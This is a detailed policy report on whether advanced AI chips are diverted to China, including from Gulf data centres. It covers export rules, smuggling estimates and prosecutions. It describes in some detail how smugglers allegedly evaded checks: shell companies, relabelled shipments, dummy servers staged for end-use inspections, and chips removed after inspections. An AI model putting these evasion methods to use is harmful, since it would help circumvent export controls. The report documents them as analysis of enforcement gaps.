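# Is chip diversion from Gulf data centres to China a real risk?

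## How restricted AI chips reach China, and how many

Chip diversion means passing an exported chip to a user, place or use that export rules do not allow. For AI chips, the term nearly always refers to diversion to China. The United States restricts the sale of its best AI chips to Chinese buyers, but large numbers have reached China anyway, often through companies in Southeast Asia. Since 2025 Washington has also approved very large chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and critics fear that Chinese companies will obtain those chips, or the use of them, too. How serious that risk is depends a good deal on how diversion has worked so far and on what scale.

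An AI chip is a processor that carries out huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of what training or running an AI model involves. Nvidia, an American company, designs the large majority of them. A server typically holds eight chips, and data centres stack servers in racks, tall cabinets that supply power, cooling and network connections. The chips are valuable for their size. One smuggled order of 2,400 Nvidia H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, the chips in a single server would cost around $400,000.

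Chips differ so much in computing power that analysts count them in H100-equivalents. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak operations per second at 8-bit precision, divided by an H100's. A B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, counts as about two and a half H100s, and an older A100 counts as about a third of one.

The United States began restricting these chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, chiefly to keep them from Chinese military and intelligence projects. Chinese developers have few good substitutes. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) looked at 22 notable models developed entirely in China whose training hardware was publicly known, and found that only two were trained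 on Chinese chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It has three main tools:

- An export licence is BIS's permission for a given export, and it can carry conditions on security and on who may use the chips.
- The Entity List names organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence.
- An end-use check is a visit by officials to confirm that the goods are where, and with whom, the exporter said they would be.

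A smuggler can evade the Entity List by setting up a shell company under a new name. Grunewald and Fist estimate that this costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, while the investigation that exposes the company takes years. When they wrote, a single US export control officer handled site visits for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

### Three routes

In the best documented route, a company outside China orders the chips, declares a permitted destination and resells them before they are used there. By December 2026 US prosecutors had brought five cases against 14 defendants over Nvidia equipment bound for China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In the Tampa case, the alleged front was Janford Realtor, a real-estate firm that had never completed a property deal. In the Houston case, prosecutors say workers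 at a warehouse replaced the Nvidia markings with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not exist. The shipments in a Los Angeles case carried valid-looking papers for Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to those countries needed no licence at the time.

Smugglers can also install chips in a data centre and remove them later, which takes longer. The $120 million order was diverted this way, according to Grunewald and Fist, who draw on reporting by *The Information*. A company in eastern China hired a broker in Malaysia, who helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address. The broker then rented space in a Malaysian data centre and housed the chips there so that any visiting Nvidia staff would find them in place. The chips left for China some weeks later.

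With remote access, the chips stay where they are and the customer uses them over the internet, usually by renting computing time. Sometimes customers bring their data to the chips in person instead. Fortune (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the finished models home. Tom's Hardware adds that the engineers' company had earlier rented through a subsidiary registered in Singapore, until the Malaysian operator asked it to register in Malaysia to avoid scrutiny.

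A Chinese company can also have a foreign subsidiary buy chips outright and run them abroad. One source told the *South China Morning Post* that such purchases probably totalled hundreds of thousands of chips. Tom's Hardware repeats the figure, but nobody has confirmed it. A CBS News investigation, summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found Chinese-owned companies in the United States that had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

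### Which rules apply

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world, with exemptions. A large middle tier of countries, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia" as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts it, faced a cap on the number of advanced chips they could import. The rule gave BIS leverage over data-centre operators, who would have had to track and report where their chips were. Critics thought the drawbacks outweighed this benefit. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries with large AI plans, among them the UAE and Saudi Arabia, might turn to Chinese technology instead. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

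From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself was. The AI Diffusion Rule absorbed this requirement, and after May 2025 exporters were unsure whether it had lapsed along with the rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May 2026, said that it still applied. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that it also covers servers containing the chips. Press coverage treated the guidance as closing a loophole and the earlier purchases by Chinese subsidiaries as legal, but according to BIS the licence requirement had existed all along. Either way, BIS told bona fide data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had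 until further notice.

Direct sales to China meanwhile became easier. Until January 2026 BIS reviewed applications for advanced chips under a presumption of denial, so applicants could expect refusal. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now judge each application on its merits if the chip is no more powerful than Nvidia's H200, a later chip in the H100 family, and ships from the United States. Approval also requires that shipments of the product to China not exceed half of what US customers have received, that an independent American laboratory test the chips, and that the Chinese recipient screen for unauthorised remote users. Blackwell chips and any sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China remain under the presumption of denial, so a Chinese company may find it easier to get an H200 in Beijing than in Kuala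 Lumpur.

Remote access was largely unregulated until 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that remotely supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. A customer also falls under the rule if its ultimate parent is Chinese, according to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, are exempt. BIS also imposed a licence requirement on exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the risk of diversion is higher than normal. Exports to buyers with US headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports.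 None of the five countries is in the Gulf, but the UAE has had its own rule since July 2026. The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had abandoned eighteen months earlier.

### Counting the chips

The most detailed public estimate of smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. The group calculates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. The estimate covers chips that physically entered the country, whether resold in transit or removed from a data centre, and excludes remote access to chips abroad.

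Epoch AI reasons that every smuggled chip could be noticed at two points, when it leaves a legitimate supply chain and when a buyer in China acquires it. Epoch estimates how many smuggled chips pass each point, then combines the two estimates.

Epoch AI's estimate starts from the cases that indictments and journalists described in 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of those H100-equivalents. Because both figures are uncertain, the model varies the Super Micro total between half the alleged value and all of it, and the Megaspeed total between zero and 50,000 chips. It also applies a discount of about 20% for false or inflated allegations. It then divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that ever comes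 to light, which Epoch AI puts at about 25%, within a range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 60% as the upper end).

The calculation is run many times with random draws from each range, but the middle values show how it works. The midpoints for the two big cases, plus all the small cases, total about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and the discount for bad reporting cuts that to roughly 150,000. Dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 600,000, while a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million and a rate of 80% gives 190,000. Epoch AI's own result for this half is a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone can produce almost the whole spread.

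Nobody has measured that rate. Epoch AI relies on figures for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), arguing that catching a repeat smuggler also exposes the earlier shipments. The true figure could well be lower. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports insiders' claims that cases had "died inside Commerce", and Epoch AI's list would include such cases only if a journalist found them. Public records show very little of the smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, searched customs data for 2023 to 2025 and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, one-ninth the value of the single Malaysian order.

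Epoch AI estimates how many chips arrive in China by multiplying the number of sellers there by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters counted 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch uses a range of 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, with each seller selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper limit for April to July 2025, when Washington had also blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls, and black-market demand jumped. Epoch then adds the chips that end users obtain without a dealer, perhaps a fifth of the total. This half of the model gives an estimate of 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

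Epoch AI then averages the two sets of simulated results, with more weight on the cases from indictments. Averaging narrows the range, which is why the published lower bound of 290,000 is higher than the lower bound of either set. That figure seems to warrant some caution because several of the same deals appear in both sets. Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to around 180,000 H100-equivalents passing through one country. That is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand, but it doesn't show whether the total is nearer 300,000 or a million.

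Grunewald and Fist arrived at a much smaller headline number, a median of about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Most of the gap comes from what they counted. Their estimate covers 2024 alone, and it is in chips, whatever their power. Epoch AI lined up the figures, along with a ChinaTalk estimate that built on the CNAS number for 2024:

| Median (90% range) | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
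|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Through 2025, H100-equivalents | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The two chip counts for 2024 are close, but Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were old A100s, so the estimates differ more in computing power. The largest increase is in 2025, when Epoch AI thinks about half the smuggled chips were Blackwells.

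The methods also differ. Grunewald and Fist did not have the Super Micro indictment to work from. They modelled shell companies selling through Chinese dealers, and gave a one-in-five chance that smugglers were also using real cloud companies as fronts, with each front buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and passing on at least 40% of them. Epoch AI took its range for the number of sellers in 2024, and most of its range for sales per seller, from Grunewald and Fist's model, so the agreement for 2024 is weaker confirmation than it looks.

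### What Nvidia has said

Nvidia said in 2025 that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware. The company had also argued that illicit trade would burden its business and that it held customers and partners to the export rules.

The denial was hard to believe even then. Gregory Allen, in written testimony to the House science committee, cited reporters who had interviewed participants in eight separate H100 smuggling networks in mid-2024, each with evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. A plea agreement in one US case has since recorded that 1,776 H100s probably reached China. Nvidia may have seen nothing wrong where it looked. The $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, and the space in Malaysia was rented to pass such an inspection. Nvidia also sells mostly to server makers, whose products then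 pass through distributors and resellers. Grunewald and Fist point out that US law gives companies little reason to look further, because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations.

By late 2026 the argument had moved on to what Nvidia knew. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, wrote that US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in the company's customer checks. Fifteen security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department on 17 November to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after seeing evidence against them, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). Nvidia's board announced a new committee the same day, and on 30 November the company said it would appoint a compliance officer who reports to the chief executive and the board.

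### The Gulf in the estimates

Neither Epoch AI nor Grunewald and Fist assign any share of the smuggled chips to the Gulf. Epoch AI's list contains no Gulf case. Grunewald and Fist looked for possible cloud fronts only in Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, and a country's absence from that list proves little, since Malaysia is missing too. Most of Epoch AI's median is undetected smuggling, which the model scales up from known cases without assigning it to any location. Both counts also stop by the end of 2025, before most of the chips Washington has approved for the Gulf could have arrived. Both leave out remote access, which lets a company in China use chips that stay in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

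## The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

Super Micro and Megaspeed are the two largest cases on Epoch AI's list, and the evidence is much stronger for Super Micro. Prosecutors have charged three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian server maker, and one of them has pleaded guilty. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and have put it on the Entity List, but no charges had been reported by late November 2026.

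### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Officers arrested Liaw and Sun in California, while Chang remained a fugitive.

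The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Prosecutors call Company-1 a "pass-through company", but it was more than a paper shell. It had executives and rented warehouses, and it bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025.

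Company-1's purchases totalled $2.5 billion, a figure that news reports often give instead as the value of what the defendants conspired to send to China. The department has given a figure for actual diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, during the block on H20 sales, when at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted. Prosecutors clearly believe that much more was diverted, and they refer to "massive quantities", but they have specified only about a fifth of the purchases. Epoch AI assumes that at least half reached China. The department's announcement gives dollar values, not numbers of chips. At the $50,000 a chip that smugglers paid in the Malaysian order, $510 million would correspond to about 10,000 chips and $2.5 billion to about 50,000, though the servers held a mix of models and these figures are very rough.

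Super Micro's compliance team grew suspicious as Company-1's orders increased, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to the indictment as detailed in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, managed the auditors' access together with Company-1's executives, and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. If this is right, insiders undermined the seller's own check. Compliance staff are in a weak position to stop a sale when a co-founder on the board wants it to go through.

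The charges also describe two inspections. The first was a Super Micro audit in August 2025, for which the defendants allegedly set out dummy servers (non-working replicas) in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of these dummies over the whole scheme, when the real servers had already gone to China. The second was an end-use check by the Commerce Department in December 2025. Before the officials arrived, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Sun then made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

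Prosecutors did not say in their announcement whether the dummies fooled anyone in either inspection. The servers diverted in the spring had been gone for about three months by the August inspection and about seven by the December one, so the inspections could expose that diversion but not prevent it. The servers were also supposedly in storage, which made them harder to check. Inspectors can ask the owner of a running server to show what it can do, but they have to judge a boxed one mostly by its appearance and serial number, and the charges describe people moving the serial numbers. The storage was arguably a warning sign, because AI servers are expensive and lose value quickly, so a genuine cloud business would want to switch them on.

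Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including one concerning obstruction of justice that was not among the March charges. AsiaOne dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, when Washington tightened the chip rules, while the account in the March announcement starts with purchases in 2024.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. His trial was set for November 2026. Patel (2026) reported in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that it has moved to March 2027 because Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. Sun's plea settles his own guilt and makes it much harder to doubt that servers went to China, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang did or knew.

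Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said that the people charged had deceived the company too. The company has cut ties with all three, and its independent directors have opened an investigation that also covers its wider export compliance programme. Prosecutors describe the compliance team as a target of the deception, though Company-1 paid Super Micro. A House committee approved a chip security bill a week after the indictment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

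### Megaspeed: what investigators have established

Megaspeed, which rents out computing power for training AI models, became one of Nvidia's biggest customers, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). US officials have been investigating whether the company helped Chinese customers obtain advanced, export-controlled Nvidia chips.

That suspicion could refer to any of three things. Megaspeed might have sent chips on to China, as Company-1 allegedly did. It might have kept them in its own data centres and rented them to Chinese customers, which was largely unregulated at the time. Or it might have bought chips for a company with a Chinese parent, which would have required a licence. Outsiders would struggle to tell these apart. A cloud company has good reasons to buy thousands of chips and let other companies use them, so neither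 a large order nor a foreign customer looks odd.

The Department of Justice (2026) published the fullest official account on 17 November, in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement gives no result for the end-use check, no number of chips and no sum of money. Epoch AI's range for Megaspeed is very wide because so little is certain.

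Whether the inquiry then stalled is in dispute. In the Taiwanese press, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) contrasts the official timeline with reports by the *New York Times* and Bloomberg that Commerce suspended its investigation or handed it over after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the investigators in August 2025. Commerce officials have denied that senior staff interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Justice Department asked for the pause. Agencies often step back when prosecutors take over, so a pause alone is weak evidence of interference. Teter may have contacted the investigators and the Justice Department may also have asked for the pause. The joint statement does not date the handover, so it does not settle which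 mattered more.

On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The listing covers anything subject to US export rules, and BIS will refuse licences by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the stated ground is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS did not claim in the rule that a diversion had occurred, or identify any chips or sites. A committee of officials from several departments made the decision, which it can do without notifying the company. The listing is therefore evidence that the US government is worried about Megaspeed, but much weaker evidence of what the company did.

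The listing also came late. By the official timeline, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months earlier, although Faisal notes that Nvidia's directory still showed Megaspeed as a cloud partner in November 2026. The listing matters more for other suppliers, such as server makers and distributors, than for Nvidia. It does not recover chips that Megaspeed already has. BIS also named subsidiaries and aliases, which makes it a little harder for the business to continue under another name, though BIS can only list the names it knows about.

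One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to press reports that Bot Mutiny cites. BIS did not name a parent company in the rule. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues. If Alibaba is the parent, an exporter would have needed a licence to sell Apex an advanced chip even for use in Singapore.

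Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation and says the allegations in the press lack verifiable evidence. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that, according to the company, Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025. Beijing has denied that Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. The Justice Department had not determined whether she did, and the answer would not show where any chips went. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said investigations there were continuing.

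*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, and that the board brought him back hours before the Entity List filing. CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* reports that lawmakers and US states are now asking whether Nvidia itself skirted the export rules.

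### Buyers inside the United States

Both cases involve buyers in Southeast Asia, but a Chinese company can also buy chips through the United States. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California are Chinese-owned. CBS describes this as potential access to the chips, and ownership alone is not evidence that anyone in China has used them.

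Export controls mostly apply when goods cross a border, so they generally do not cover a chip sold and used in California. The new remote access rule does not cover it either, because BIS wrote that rule for overseas data centres. If the owner later ships the chip abroad, the controls apply, but by then the seller no longer has it and enforcement depends on somebody noticing the shipment.

Some smaller prosecutions also involve people inside the United States. The four defendants in the Tampa case, two US citizens and two Chinese nationals, all lived in the country, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. In another case, described in the department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, prosecutors allege that the three defendants sought millions of dollars'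 worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and meant to ship them through Thailand. The department says it has charged 17 people in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling since President Trump returned to office. That is slightly more than the EconoTimes count, which covered only Nvidia equipment bound for China.

### What the two cases share

Company-1 and Megaspeed were both large customers in Southeast Asia with a plausible reason to want many chips. A basic background check should have caught the real-estate firm in Tampa, but for these two it would not have been enough to check that the buyer existed, had premises and could pay. The seller also needed to know whether the servers were running and who was using them.

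In the Super Micro case, the alleged failure came at that point. When the compliance team asked whether Company-1 had room for the servers, the defendants allegedly answered with false leases and dummy servers. Investigators have published nothing comparable about Megaspeed, so it shouldn't be assumed to have used the same methods. The June 2025 end-use check of Megaspeed may have found every chip in place. That would count against physical smuggling but reveal little about who was using the chips.

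According to the official accounts, Super Micro's compliance staff seem to have been the first to doubt Company-1, and Commerce identified Megaspeed through its monitoring. In those accounts, Nvidia did not raise the alarm in either case. Neither warning led quickly to public action. Company-1 was still buying in 2025, and prosecutors brought charges only in March 2026. Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for about two years after Commerce began to investigate. So far, the only allegations a defendant has admitted in either case are those to which Sun pleaded guilty.

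## The Gulf data centres: rules, safeguards and evidence

Two state-backed companies are at the centre of the Gulf's AI plans. G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and its subsidiary Core42 runs its cloud computing business. Humain is the Saudi government's AI company. Unlike the shell companies in the smuggling cases, which can disappear once the chips have gone, G42 and Humain want American chips for years to come and would risk that supply if caught passing chips on. Critics have mostly worried about the companies' relations with China, especially G42's.

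G42 used equipment from the Chinese technology group Huawei and held shares in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Under American pressure, it sold its Chinese holdings and agreed to remove the Huawei hardware. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. As part of the deal, the two companies consulted the American and UAE governments and drew up a binding agreement on security and responsible use. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the State Department hinted that it still had concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei.

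### From the 2025 agreements to the first chips

When President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the first part, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with Nvidia and other American companies. Saudi Arabia announced large deals of its own. Rules from the Biden years still required a licence for every sale of advanced chips to either country, so the announcements did not themselves permit any exports.

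The first large approvals came in November 2025. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, reports that the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, a Blackwell chip, "to both G42 and Humain". That could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 between them, but the first reading fits the power figures better. Just Security describes the approvals as enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. Humain has since announced a project with about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, or roughly 3 kilowatts a chip. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need about 109 megawatts and half as many would need about 54.

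Commerce authorised the sales with what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It also reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges first. Just Security notes that the approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser paid half a billion dollars for a stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The timing is one reason critics hesitate to treat the approvals as purely a security judgement, though it doesn't prove a bargain.

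The companies had wanted far more. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years. Deliveries were also slow. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. The first Nvidia chips reached the UAE in May 2026, according to 商傳媒's *美國升級阿聯酋出口地位 Core42稱強化AI供應鏈安全* (2026). The size of G42's first batch was not public. By then Iranian drones and missiles had hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, which slowed construction further.

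### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS changed its export licensing rules for the UAE in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register. BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which goods need a licence, and it moved the UAE out of two restricted groups and into A:5, which contains many of America's closest allies. On its own, that move would have ended the licence requirement for nearly all chip sales to the UAE, but BIS kept the requirement and exempted a list of approved recipients.

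| Recipient | Licence needed for advanced chips? |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 and Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies in the UAE, including unlisted state-owned ones | Yes |
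| Humain and other recipients in Saudi Arabia | Yes |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list. An exporter therefore cannot send chips to Core42 without a licence if it knows that an unlisted Emirati company will run them, and G42 cannot hand its chips to such a company later. Shipping them on to China would still require a licence. The condition does not cover distributors or freight companies along the way, and the diversion in the Super Micro case allegedly happened at that stage.

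BIS also kept its rules on forbidden users and uses, including the Entity List. The law firm analysis *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) notes that companies remain liable if they take part in a transaction knowing of a violation, and that "knowing" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. These rules also apply to approved companies, but officials can enforce them only after someone discovers a violation. Under a licence, officials could examine the buyer and its plans before the chips left.

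The approval of G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says that the two companies will have to apply to stay on the list if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. BIS doesn't define the phrase, which could refer to where the companies are incorporated, where they are headquartered or who owns them. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which would give US authorities more oversight. If the companies have to reapply, the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

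The deadline probably also acts as a safeguard, because evidence of diversion before April 2027 could lose G42 its approval just when it needs a favourable decision. The strength of that safeguard depends on whether Washington would really refuse. It would have strong reasons not to, since BIS's reasons for the rule include the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its investments there.

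Saudi Arabia got no such rule, so Humain still needs licences. BIS can therefore decide how many chips it receives and set conditions on their use. Chips for the 500-megawatt data centre that Elon Musk announced with Humain in November 2025 also need licences, even though xAI needs none for chips in the UAE. This difference may not last, as Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington offers similar treatment to other Gulf states, and Just Security expects Saudi Arabia to ask for it.

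### Who checks

BIS calls the UAE "a regional leader" in controlling trade in sensitive goods. It has an export control officer presence there and says it works closely with the Emirati authorities to monitor American technology. This gives BIS some capacity for end-use checks, but it doesn't say how many officers it has there or how often they will visit data centres. The published list also doesn't tie the approval of G42 and Core42 to particular sites, because BIS left the address column blank for both companies. Exporters may do more checking themselves. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but to focus more on compliance and end-use checks after the turmoil at the company.

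Core42 rejects the suggestion that the July rule weakened security. Its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, responded on social media on 19 July to commentary he considered "inaccurate", according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). He said Core42 had built its safeguards with help from the US government and Microsoft, and that the UAE's improved status would not lead it to loosen them. He described the physical and digital protections as a "gold standard".

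This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the safeguards disappeared immediately. A company that has already installed access controls and trained its staff has little reason to scrap them, particularly before a renewal. Morgan Lewis thinks the compliance systems built for earlier licences will shape what Washington expects of other companies in the region. But Al Kaissi was vouching for his own company, and critics object that Washington gave up its power to enforce his assurance. Just Security argues that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions that Commerce imposed on earlier shipments.

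### Have chips left the Gulf for China?

Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, which runs through 2025, includes none from a Gulf data centre. Just Security's critique of the July rule, published later that month, doesn't cite one either, although such a case would have been the best evidence for its argument. This is mildly reassuring, but there has been little time for diversion to happen. Humain had received its first Blackwells only seven months earlier, and G42 its first batch only about two months earlier. The Super Micro scheme allegedly ran for much longer than that before prosecutors brought charges.

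The UAE's role as a trading hub is a separate problem. Press reports have named the country as a transit point for chips bound for China. A smuggler using that route needs a trading company and a freight handler, and the chips may never enter a data centre. These reports are therefore poor evidence about what G42 does with its chips, although they do show that smugglers would have a way to move chips out of the country if they obtained any. BIS acknowledges in the July rule that illicit procurement networks might exploit the UAE's new status and transport links. The most important safeguard here is that BIS kept the licence requirement for unlisted companies, so a small trading firm in Dubai still cannot lawfully import advanced chips without a licence.

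### Counting racks

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and a supporter of the Gulf deals, argued in 2025 that the chips would be hard to smuggle because they sit in server racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons. He said someone could check that they are still there by visiting the data centre and counting them.

Nvidia's standard GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so 35,000 chips fill about 486 racks. At a minute per rack, one inspector could count them in a working day. Dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case would probably not fool the inspector, because racks in a working data centre draw power, give off heat and run programs. Removing many racks would leave a visible gap and cut the site's electricity use.

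Size is less of an obstacle before installation, when servers travel by ordinary freight, as they allegedly did in the Super Micro case. If Gulf chips went missing on the way to the data centre, a count there would reveal it only if the inspector knew how many should have arrived. Smugglers can also take chips out after an inspection, as they did with the 2,400 H100s in Malaysia. They could leave the racks behind, since the chips sit in trays that technicians can remove. So the argument holds for a site that inspectors visit repeatedly, with delivery records and permission to look inside the racks. BIS has not publicly committed to such visits.

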